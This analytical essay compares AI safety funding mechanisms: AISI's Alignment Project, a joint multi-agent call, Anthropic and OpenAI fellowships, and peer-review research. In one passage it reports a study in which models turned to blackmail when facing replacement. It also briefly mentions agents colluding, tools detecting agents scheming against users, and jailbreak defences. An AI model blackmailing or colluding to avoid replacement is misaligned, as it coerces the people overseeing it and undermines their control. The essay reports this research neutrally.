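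Each shortlisted team had three or four weeks to work with a Research Sponsor on its research questions, methods, risks and budget. Grantmakers give similar help with bespoke grants, but AISI offered it to 101 teams at once. If the sponsors gave every team equal attention, they spent about 40% of their time on the 41 projects that did not get funding in the round. Some of that work may still be useful if those teams take their improved proposals to other funders.

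Sponsors had no vote on the proposals they had helped to write, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". A separate panel assessed the proposals and a selection board made the decisions. This makes favoritism less likely, but the panel has to learn about each project from scratch, and the sponsor, who knows it best, takes no part in the final assessment. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, has been leaving more of the decision to the investigator.

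After making an award, AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears once they have reported on their milestones, and a sponsor typically holds a monthly call with each team. For 60 year-long projects, that would come to 720 calls, compared with about 120 if AISI checked in every six months, as Coefficient Giving usually does. This routine more likely comes from the way AISI handles public money than from pooling. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the same monthly payments for the Challenge Fund, which is AISI's own program and awards up to £200,000 per project.

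### Five months to an award

AISI expected to announce its decisions between November 5 and 19, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. The stages of its Challenge Fund add up to about the same length of time, so AISI apparently didn't expect the extra partners to delay decisions.

In practice the first round took much longer, and Irving was still looking for money a week after the last planned decision date. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced its grant on February 10, five months after applications closed. AISI published the full list about ten days later. Some teams may have heard privately before then. Even so, the process was slower than the four months an applicant to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call might have waited, and far slower than Resolution's six weeks.

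The search for donors probably explains part of the delay. AISI could have spent its original £15 million on time, but waiting let it fund more projects. Even the strongest applicants, whom it could have paid from the original fund, may have had to wait for the new money. AISI could have avoided this by announcing the first grants in November and adding others as donors joined.

### Whether outside reviewers relieve the shortage

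In the forum thread on the grantmaker shortage, David T suggested that funders bring in part-time outside reviewers. AISI reports that "expert reviewers" assessed the full proposals in depth, but does not say how many there were, how many worked elsewhere or how long they spent. Irving says he and AISI's alignment team did the first round of reading, so any outside help came at the second stage, which had only 101 proposals but took longer per proposal.

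If three outside reviewers each spent three hours on every one of those proposals, they would spend 909 hours in total, or about half of one person's working year. If they are AI safety researchers, the field loses that much research time to save the funder the same amount of grantmaking time. This doesn't create any new expertise, but it may be worthwhile when grantmakers are scarcer than researchers. Taking a few hours from each of many people may also disrupt less work than taking half a year from one.

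In a small field, the people best able to judge a proposal are often applicants themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists seven outside advisers to the Alignment Project, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the 60 grants. The advisers' stated job is to guide the project's direction, and there is no sign that Bengio helped judge LawZero's proposal. AISI had also told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. But each conflict can rule out one of the field's few reviewers who know the subject well.

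Reviewers from other disciplines can help more. An economist who has never worked on AI safety can check whether a model of incentives is coherent, and this takes no time away from safety research. Someone who understands alignment still has to judge whether the result would make AI systems safer, so outside review can do more to relieve the shortage of people who can check technical work than the shortage of people who can judge its value. Reviewers may also disagree with each other, and studies of research funding have tried to measure this disagreement.

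### The round that did not open

In February 2026, AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had changed the project's website to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, but still expected to run other academic grant programs.

Staffing may have been one reason for the change. Irving left to lead Resolution, and other members of the alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, went with him. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution may have helped draw some of the field's more experienced evaluators away from a public grant program. A lack of money could also explain the change, since the first round had needed extra donors to fund 60 projects.

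A shared call leaves many donors dependent on one team. In AISI's case, a single decision closed a route to money from governments, companies and foundations. If AISI's partners had each run a small call, one of them could have stopped without much effect on the others. A donor that had relied on AISI's reviewers would also have gained little of the experience needed to run a replacement. AISI had told rejected applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round, so some may have been waiting for one.

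### A joint call on systems of many AI agents

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced another, smaller call on June 11, shared with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is supporting it. The call is about what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organizations negotiate, trade and otherwise interact. Agents that seem safe in isolation might, for example, collude or set off a sudden burst of economic activity.

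| | Alignment Project, first round | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|
| Total | £27 million (about $36 million) | Up to $10 million |
| Backers | 16 | 5 |
| Who runs it | AISI | Schmidt Sciences |
| Grant size | Usually £50,000–£1 million | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1 million |
| Project length | Usually 6–24 months | 1–2 years |
| Deadline | September 10, 2025 | August 8, 2026 |
| Awards | Announced February 2026 | Expected autumn 2026 |

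The partners had to agree on a subject, but their interests already overlapped. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists three recent papers that inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself. Schmidt Sciences already had programs on trustworthy AI and AI agents. The call covers some of each partner's agenda. It asks for realistic test environments, research on how networks of agents behave, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents at scale.

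The partners found it harder to combine their rules. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs at 10%, but only for projects that it funds. Applicants don't know which partner will fund them, so a university that normally charges more must either hope for another funder or budget for 10% from the start. Many will probably budget for 10%, which would extend the strictest partner's rule to projects that other partners fund. Applicants must also meet seven common criteria and an eighth that covers "additional funder-specific considerations". The funder that picks a project can then add its own conditions to the award.

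Some of these conditions affect when the money arrives. Schmidt Sciences funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts, with later gifts depending on progress. It can pay more up front if a university must have several years' funding in hand before hiring a postdoctoral researcher. Before paying a recipient outside the US, it may need an outside service to confirm that the institution counts as a charity under US law, which can take up to 90 days.

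A shared call can also have only two funders. The Astralis Foundation had one partner, Macroscopic Ventures, for its call on middle powers. The call gave researchers a way to be considered for Macroscopic's money even if they had no contacts there.

### What each funder gets

A shared call saves the most work when many people would otherwise apply to several funders. If five funders ran separate calls and the same 800 people applied to each, applicants would write 4,000 applications and staff would read them all, compared with 800 for a shared call. The saving is smaller if the funders want to fund different things, because separate calls would attract different people.

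It also shrinks if each funder insists on making its own choice. AISI's guidance allowed every partner in the Alignment Project to review and score applications by its own criteria. If all 16 had spent half an hour on each of the 101 full proposals, they would have used another 808 hours. OpenAI avoided this work by accepting AISI's choices, but gave up control over which projects its money supported. That mattered little to OpenAI, which wanted to fund ideas that might not fit any one company's plans, but it would have mattered more to a foundation interested only in, say, detecting deception in language models.

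The first 60 projects span many fields. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. Other grants went to learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn, and to cognitive science. This range is not the result of a compromise between 16 backers with different tastes.

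When the Alignment Project opened, Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, described a core aim as getting more experts in theoretical fields to work on safety, including people who had never done so. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* accordingly groups its questions by academic discipline, so that an economist or a complexity theorist can go straight to the relevant part. The institute also welcomes projects on other questions, provided they address how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions or how to build systems that don't attempt them.

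AISI could be more open to theory than Open Philanthropy had been in its 2025 call, because Irving's team knew the subject. Donors who joined the Alignment Project could draw on that expertise as well as save staff time, so they could fund work that their own staff might have had trouble judging. They also had to rely on AISI's view of which theories were worth pursuing.

Grantees have less flexibility than they would with many bespoke grants. AISI's funding agreements are usually not negotiable, and they end if the lead researcher moves to another university. Rules on publishing and on payments to companies depend on which partner provides the money. AISI did allow later start dates for teams that needed to hire. It had recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, but the ELLIS researchers reported a two-year grant from AISI's parent department.

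## Fellowships and grant programs run by AI developers

OpenAI let AISI choose which Alignment Project teams to support with OpenAI's money. AI developers also run their own programs. Most of the recent ones are fellowships, in which the company chooses promising people before settling on their projects. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) compares OpenAI's new fellowship with programs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. But OpenAI's first large program for outside safety researchers was much closer to an ordinary call for proposals.

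### OpenAI's fast grants

In December 2023, OpenAI and its partner Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered outside researchers $10 million for work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI's own "superalignment" team worked on the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could receive $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The topics included interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalization", the study of how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it.

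OpenAI promised to reply to applicants within four weeks of the February 18, 2024 deadline. The main application was short, and grantees only had to send a brief email each quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI also hoped to give students their computing money directly, so that they could decide how to spend it without going through their universities.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applications it received, how many grants it awarded, or whether it met its four-week target. At the advertised grant sizes, $10 million could have paid for between five and a hundred grants. We therefore can't tell how selective the program was or how much staff time it took.

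According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, three months after the deadline. OpenAI had planned office hours and an online chat group where grantees could talk to its researchers, so grantees may have lost some of the people they expected to learn from. Anthropic later listed two of the staff credited on the launch announcement, Jan Leike and Collin Burns, as possible mentors for its own fellows. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but there is no sign of a second round.

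### Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic started its fellowship in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Anthropic thought many talented engineers wanted to work on safety but didn't know how to move into the field. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part.

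Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship need strong Python skills and must be free to work full-time, but they don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. In a posting from spring 2026, Anthropic also required fellows to live and have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, and did not sponsor visas. Fellows in the US received $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that comes to roughly $127,000 per fellow, not counting mentors' time.

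Candidates go through an application and reference check, then technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic's researchers then pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. The mentors work on subjects such as interpretability, safeguards against misuse, and "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the misbehavior.

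Very few applicants get in. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites a May 2026 forum guide that puts the acceptance rate near 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications, which would mean a little over 30 places. The same guide gives 3–10% for other selective full-time programs. AISI funded 7.5% of its applications, but fellowship candidates don't have to plan a project, so more people can apply with little preparation.

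In the spring posting, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. In its latest announcement, Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company. These are different measures, since a fellow can write a paper without publishing it or turn down an offer. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. Results may have weakened somewhat as the program grew, but no one can check unless Anthropic publishes figures for each cohort.

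In mid-2026, Anthropic announced that it was extending the fellowship beyond safety to teams across the company. A careers notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists five tracks for January 2027: safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine learning systems. Work in the last two could make models more capable or cheaper to run without making them safer. Counting all Anthropic fellows as outside safety researchers will therefore overstate how much safety work the company supports.

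### Other programs in 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, privacy, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI has not announced how many fellows it chose, and the first cohort is still working.

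Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25. That twelve-week wait is three times as long as the one it had promised for its fast grants, so choosing people instead of projects evidently doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

Anthropic added a residency this autumn for professors, founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. It pays residents the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and gives each one a mentor and time for self-study. The residency reaches people who would be unlikely to leave a senior job for a fellow's stipend.

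For comparison, the table also includes two programs that AI developers don't run. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, and MATS pairs its fellows with mentors from several organizations.

| Program | Length | Pay per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows (safety) | 4 months | About $16,700 | About $15,000 |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | About $29,000–42,000 | Included, amount not announced |
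| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Stipend, amount not in the announcement | Included, amount not in the announcement |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 | About $15,000 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | About $5,400 | About $8,700 |

Constellation offers about the same computing budget as Anthropic but roughly half the pay. A researcher accepted by both would need a strong reason to choose Constellation's program, which has no tie to a developer.

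Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases some of its models for anyone to download, still gives grants for projects. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. One suggested project is to train models to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them. The company deliberately left its list of topics incomplete and invited any safety project that more credits would speed up. The credits don't pay anyone's salary, so the scheme mostly suits people who already have a job or another grant.

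### Judging people and supervising them later

A developer choosing a fellow can skip most of a grant investigation because it hasn't settled on a project yet, every fellow gets the same package, and there is no new organization to check. Staff mainly need to decide whether the candidate can do good research. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials, and OpenAI sets similar priorities.

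Even so, screening can take a lot of time when few applicants get in. Spending 15 minutes on each of 2,000 applications would take 500 hours, which is about 16 hours per fellow if there are 32 places. At the same reading speed, the earlier example of a call with 500 applications and 40 grants came to about three hours per grant. Interviews and research discussions add substantially to the staff time, though coding tests may be quick to mark.

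Developers have passed much of the work of running these programs to Constellation. It manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship. OpenAI's fellows can use Constellation's Berkeley workspace, and the contact address for applicants to OpenAI's program is also at Constellation. Constellation can use what it learns about selection in one program to improve the next, and company researchers have fewer applications to read. But if the same staff screen people for OpenAI, Anthropic and Astra, a candidate they misjudge could miss out on several programs.

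More of the company's own effort comes after the award. A mentor who spends three hours a week with each fellow would spend 51 hours per fellow over 17 weeks, compared with about 33 hours per grant for all the screening and investigation in the earlier example. At that rate, 200 fellows would take more than 10,000 hours, or between five and six working years. Neither company has published how much time its mentors spend, and half an hour a week would come to less than nine hours per fellow.

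Only part of the time mentors spend on fellows should count as evaluation, because mentoring also produces research. A fellow can test an idea that a mentor has had no time to pursue, and the mentor may well have spent those hours on the same problem anyway. But mentors come from the small group of people who can lead safety research, so a fellowship, like outside review, saves grantmakers' time partly by using researchers' time. OpenAI's fast grants had no assigned mentors and offered quarterly emails and optional office hours instead.

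Supervision also allows mentors to correct mistakes that a grantmaker would have to catch before awarding a grant. If an experiment fails in the third week, the mentor and fellow can change the research question immediately. A grantee on a fixed plan would need the grantmaker's permission, and a grantmaker who checks in every six months might not learn of the failure until the money was spent. A developer can therefore accept a vague starting point, since it has committed at most four months and a little over $100,000.

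However, the standard package limits what a fellowship can support. A research team with its own staff, or a study that needs two years of data, doesn't fit into four months of one person's time. OpenAI's earlier program had room for such cases because applicants could request up to $2 million, and students with unusual computing needs could apply for an ordinary grant. Anthropic's fellowship can sometimes be extended, but it is still meant for individuals.

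### Whose agenda the fellows serve

A fellow's project is likely to fit the developer's agenda closely, since a company researcher usually proposed it. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a few examples, and Anthropic made the method a key part of the stricter safeguards it applies to its more dangerous models. Few grants from an open call could influence a widely used AI system so directly. Even professors who join Anthropic's residency will work on problems its researchers have outlined.

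Fellows get limited inside access. In the spring posting, Anthropic told applicants that they would mainly use public models and interfaces, and OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its models but no access to its internal systems. Outsiders could therefore, in principle, repeat much of the work, and the main benefit fellows get from the company, besides money, is a good mentor.

People with deeper access to a company tend to work on things closer to its products. Anthropic offers its Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who are experts in fields such as philosophy, economics and law, $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. They can use internal tools for evaluating models, and their job includes improving how well Anthropic's model, Claude, reasons in their field. This may help make AI wiser, but it also improves the company's product.

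OpenAI describes its fellowship as support for "independent" research. Fellows come from outside the company and may work remotely, but OpenAI selects them, pays them, assigns their mentors and may later decide whether to hire them. Fellows who hope for a job have a reason to avoid upsetting the company, which could affect the projects they choose even if nobody censors their work.

Anthropic's record is fairly reassuring on whether it will publish fellows' findings that reflect badly on its own models. Its fellows placed 16 leading models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails. Models, including Anthropic's, sometimes turned to harmful behavior such as blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. The company published the result and now uses it to advertise the fellowship. Other fellows built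 Petri, an auditing tool that anyone can use to test models, including Anthropic's.

But evidence that a model misbehaves also supports a company's case for doing more safety research. Anthropic would find it harder to welcome a study arguing that it releases models too quickly or lobbies against useful laws. A mentor inside Anthropic would also have to be willing to propose or accept such a study. None of the fellows' projects that Anthropic highlights makes such an argument, though a list of highlights can't show whether anyone tried to do one that did.

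OpenAI required recipients of its fast grants to make their results public. OpenAI's fellows must produce a "substantial research output", but the fellowship announcement doesn't commit anyone to publishing it. Anthropic aims for public outputs such as papers. Neither company appears to have explained who would make the final decision about publishing a result that embarrassed it.

OpenAI has published more detailed rules for outsiders who do have access to its systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models and safeguards on site. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods, disputes and publication. The fellowship trains new researchers, which doesn't call for the same precautions as checking a company's claims, but fellows' work is not a substitute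 for that checking.

Critics have also questioned why OpenAI started the fellowship. The Next Web reports that the company announced it hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow. According to that investigation, OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team and a later team that worked on readiness for advanced AI, and had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in tax filings. The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because the company had already set the dates and arranged the workspace, so it can't have designed the program that day. The loss of the teams is a more serious concern, because fellows who stay for five months and can't see internal systems could not do the work of a permanent safety team.

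It is harder to say whether developers' fellowships neglect whole subjects. Anthropic's research areas overlap heavily with those in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, and Anthropic also supports work on whether AI systems might have welfare, which most AI safety calls leave out. It gives less attention to the theoretical fields that AISI tried to attract, as one would expect from a program for four-month experiments. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorted the projects at MATS and three other fellowships by theme, but none of the four is run by a developer. Applying the same method to fellowship projects at Anthropic and OpenAI could show which themes are missing.

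### Developer money in other people's calls

A developer can avoid most of these conflicts by helping to fund a call for proposals that someone else runs, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project. The recipients don't depend on the company for supervision, and they can spend a year or more on a question that none of its researchers would have proposed. But the developer loses the chance to get to know people it might hire.

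The AI Safety Fund lies somewhere in between. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, announces its grants. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. The fund found them through several calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. No single company supplies a mentor for each project, but an industry fund still chose the topics. They all concern particular risks from AI systems, and none of the calls was about how AI companies govern themselves.

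Apollo Research is one of the recipients, for work on tools that detect when AI agents are scheming against their users. It is also among the organizations now assessing OpenAI from the inside. This doesn't mean Apollo will be lenient with OpenAI, but it shows how hard it is for a specialist group to avoid industry money altogether. Disclosure helps, and so does having other funders large enough to replace that money if a developer withdraws it because it dislikes the findings.

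### Careers after a fellowship

Anthropic reports that over 35% of its fellows have joined the company. At that rate, a program with 200 alumni would have supplied about 70 employees. At roughly $127,000 per fellow, Anthropic would have spent about $360,000 for each person who joined, not counting mentors' time. It also got the research and four months to assess each candidate, so the fellowship may well be worth the money as recruitment alone. That makes it more likely to last than a grant program that depends on one team's enthusiasm.

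The fellowship's effect on the number of people working on AI safety is less clear. Anthropic told applicants they might be a good fit if they were excited to move into full-time safety research and interested in a job at the company. It then chose a tiny share of them, using tests much like those in a job interview. Many of those chosen would probably have found work in the field anyway, and some might have joined Anthropic without a fellowship. The 35% figure therefore reflects both the program's effect and the selection of people who were already likely to succeed.

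Opportunity Desk (2025), a website that advertises fellowships, repeats Astra's own figure that more than 80% of the program's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This is more than twice Anthropic's figure, but it includes jobs at any organization, while Anthropic's includes only jobs at Anthropic. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into safety work elsewhere but gives no number.

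It would be better to compare fellows with applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. With more than 2,000 applicants for about 30 places, there should be many of these, and Constellation would know who they are. If most of them were working in AI safety two years later, the fellowship would have made less difference than the headline figures suggest. Neither Anthropic nor Constellation appears to have published this comparison.

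## What studies of research funding have measured about open calls

AI safety funders rarely publish how long people spend applying to their calls, or how often two reviewers would choose the same projects. Researchers have measured both at public science agencies, which have run competitive calls for decades. Most of the evidence comes from medical research, where application forms are long and a fixed budget limits the number of awards, so only some of it applies to a private funder with a short form and room to spend more.

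### What applying costs

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) received 3,727 proposals for its main grant scheme in March 2012 and funded 731. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed applicants soon after the deadline, before the results came out, and later matched 285 of them to the outcomes of their 632 proposals. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, counting everyone on the team, and a resubmission took 28. The whole round took about 550 working years, worth AU$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the scheme's budget.

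Divided among the winners, those years come to about 173 working days of applicants' time per grant. Spending ten more days on a proposal didn't seem to improve its chances, and researchers who submitted several could not predict which ones would win. The survey relied on memory, and only 30 of the 51 research offices contacted agreed to pass it on, but the success rate in the sample matched the national rate of 21%. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) likewise found no link between time spent and success among 195 astronomers and psychologists seeking US federal money. Their average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and colleagues another 55.

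A more recent British survey, *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), also counted reviewers' time. It covered four schemes at two public research councils. Preparing and judging one application cost about £24,400, or 3% of the average amount requested. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so there were about four applications for each grant, and together they cost 13% of the grant's value. Applicants bore 89% of this cost, and reviewers and panel members bore the rest. The figures exclude the councils' own staff costs, and only 11% of the people surveyed replied.

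Applicants get some benefit from the time they spend applying. In the same survey, 80% said that applying had improved their thinking at least somewhat, and 85% said it had helped them form new collaborations. Even so, a funder that counts only its own hours will miss most of the time its call takes. This matters in AI safety because many applicants are the scarce researchers whom funders want to support.

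The Australian total would greatly overstate the time applicants spend on a typical AI safety call, though. For its governance call, Open Philanthropy suggested an hour for an expression of interest and six hours for a full proposal. If 500 people submitted expressions of interest, 100 of them went on to write full proposals, and 40 won grants, applicants would spend 1,100 hours in total, or less than four working days per grant, before the funder began any investigation. Nobody has published how long applicants actually took, and someone hoping for $1 million may spend days on a short form.

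### Why applicants' effort can approach the value of the research

In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) adapted an economic model of contests in which a funder can pay for a fixed share of projects. The funder can't directly observe the scientific value of each researcher's idea, so it pays for the strongest proposals. Writing a strong proposal takes time away from research, but less time if the idea is good. Each researcher decides how much effort to put into a proposal by weighing the chance of winning against the research they would give up.

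The result is easiest to follow if we assume that reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Suppose the funder can pay for ten projects. The researcher with the eleventh-best idea would give up research worth nearly as much as their proposed project to win a grant. The tenth researcher therefore has to write a proposal so strong that matching it would require the eleventh to give up at least that much. Because the tenth idea is only slightly better than the eleventh, the tenth researcher also gives up almost the whole value of their project. Researchers with much better ideas can write an equally strong proposal in less time, so the grant is still well worth having for them.

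In the paper's main example, the value of the research an applicant gives up to write a given proposal is inversely proportional to the value of the idea. If *v\** is the value of the project at the cutoff, a winner whose project is worth *v* gives up research worth *v\**²/*v*. The table applies this formula to the paper's example, in which the best possible project is worth 1, the worst is worth 0.25, and good ideas are rare.

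| Share of projects funded | Average value of a funded project | Research given up per funded project | Loss as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 58% |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 78% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95% |

A more selective funder gets better projects, but the effort applicants put into competing rises faster than the quality of the projects. When very few can win, all the winners are close to the cutoff, and the effort cancels out nearly all the value the grants add.

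Two changes make the model more realistic. Researchers also want grants for prestige and promotion, which makes them work harder on proposals without improving the funder's choice. If those rewards are large enough, preparing proposals can displace more research than the grants fund. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the effort put into proposals, because perfecting one is less worthwhile if reviewers can't tell which are best. The gain from each grant still shrinks as awards become scarcer, but it need not fall to zero.

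Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the argument rather than fitting them to data. The model also assumes that applicants know the competition well enough to judge how much effort it takes to win, which is more likely in an annual national round than in a new call. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much a real call wastes, but the reasoning helps identify when a call will be wasteful.

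The race depends on a limited number of awards. If a funder will support everything above a fixed bar, each applicant only has to show that their project clears it, however good the other projects are. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call was fairly close to this, because Open Philanthropy was ready to spend well over $40 million if the applications were good enough. But applicants also compete when staff time is short. Once the governance team raised its bar because it had too many applications, applicants were in effect competing for a fixed number of investigations. The Alignment Project, which funded 7.5% of its applications from a limited budget, was closer still to the model.

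Gross and Bergstrom discuss two ways to reduce the waste. One is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. The research lost per funded project then depends on how many proposals qualify for the draw, not on how few win. The average funded project is somewhat weaker, but researchers have less reason to perfect their proposals. A short-staffed AI safety funder could use the lottery to choose which proposals to investigate, so that a grantmaker would still check each project before funding it.

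They also suggest letting program staff look for promising researchers and projects themselves, as grantmakers do for bespoke grants. This spares applicants most of the competition, but Gross and Bergstrom warn that it may favor people who have already succeeded and create new barriers for groups historically left out of science.

### Shorter forms and two-stage calls

If the size of the prize determines how hard people work, a shorter application form may save them little work. The NHMRC simplified its application in 2014. Gross and Bergstrom report that the new form was half as long, yet researchers spent more time on it, both individually and in total. *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (Medical Xpress, 2015) also reports that the total time rose. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced their twice-yearly competitions with a yearly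 two-stage one, partly to reduce applicants' work. The total work barely changed, and the divisions later dropped the two-stage process.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have affected the results, such as applicants having to learn a new form. But they are a reason not to assume that a form half as long takes half the time.

A first stage also saves applicants more work when it rejects more of them. Herbert and colleagues considered an EOI that takes a quarter as long as a full proposal and rejects 30% of applicants. If none of the text can be reused, total work falls by only 5%, because everyone writes the EOI and 70% still write the proposal. If the EOI rejects 87%, as the Alignment Project's did, the saving rises to 62%. A short first stage is therefore most useful when staff are willing to reject most applicants at that point. If a funder tries to be encouraging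 and invites more than three-quarters of applicants to continue, the first stage adds more work than it saves.

*Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes four rounds of a small, quick funding scheme that the Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation ran in 2012 and 2013. Applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and got a decision in six to eight weeks. The center interviewed the strongest candidates before choosing whom to fund.

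The center awarded 21 grants, worth AU$1.2 million in total, from 228 eligible applications. If the seven-day average holds for all the applications, applicants spent about 78 days per grant awarded. This is less than half the NHMRC figure, but the grants were so much smaller that applicants spent about five times as much time per dollar. A short form doesn't make a call efficient for applicants if many people compete for a few small awards. AI safety calls with a 300-word first stage and grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars should take much less applicant time per dollar, provided that applicants don't spend long on the 300 words.

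### Whether reviewers agree

Applicants may accept the burden of applying if the process picks the best projects. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by recreating the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. In the study, 43 reviewers evaluated 25 real applications, most of them rating two each, and neither their scores nor their written comments showed agreement about quality. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

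However, all 25 applications had already won NIH funding. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) argues that this makes the finding misleading. It uses a measure called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. If every proposal is good, reviewers have little difference to detect, so reliability can fall to zero even if the same reviewers could easily tell a good proposal from a bad one.

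Erosheva and colleagues measured the reliability of reviewers' scores on 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores reached 0.61, which they call good. When they kept only about the top two-thirds of the applications, the estimated reliability dropped to zero, as in the study by Pier and colleagues.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard of 0.75. Little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others, so training individual reviewers probably wouldn't help much. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than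 other reviewers, and reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large set of European Union proposals, found that reviewers' scores were generally very close. But close scores give a funder little help in choosing if every proposal gets between 85 and 90 out of 100. The Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, had both the smallest disagreements and the lowest reliability, because its reviewers scored most applications about the same.

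For an AI safety funder, these studies support using a quick first stage to remove weak applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weaker applications about 81–82% of the time, but only 33–35% for the top ones. Choosing between good proposals is much harder, which was the problem Hazell described on the governance team. A funder with enough money can avoid many of these close decisions by funding both proposals, but an agency with a fixed budget can't.

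Grantmakers may also judge applications better than reviewers' scores suggest, because they can question the applicant, call a former colleague and ask for changes to the plan. None of these studies tested that kind of investigation. But if only one grantmaker reads each EOI, the funder loses the benefit of averaging several opinions. The funder could test how much this matters by having two grantmakers independently read the same 50 EOIs. At 15 minutes per EOI, the second reading would take about 12 hours.

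### Whether scores predict results

Even when reviewers agree, their scores may not predict which research will be productive. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha analyzed more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants and found that those with better review scores tended to lead to more productive research. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants whose scores put them in the top 20%. Within that group, the scores poorly predicted how often other scientists cited the resulting papers. *Research Funding*, an article arguing for a modified lottery, describes the predictions as hardly better than chance.

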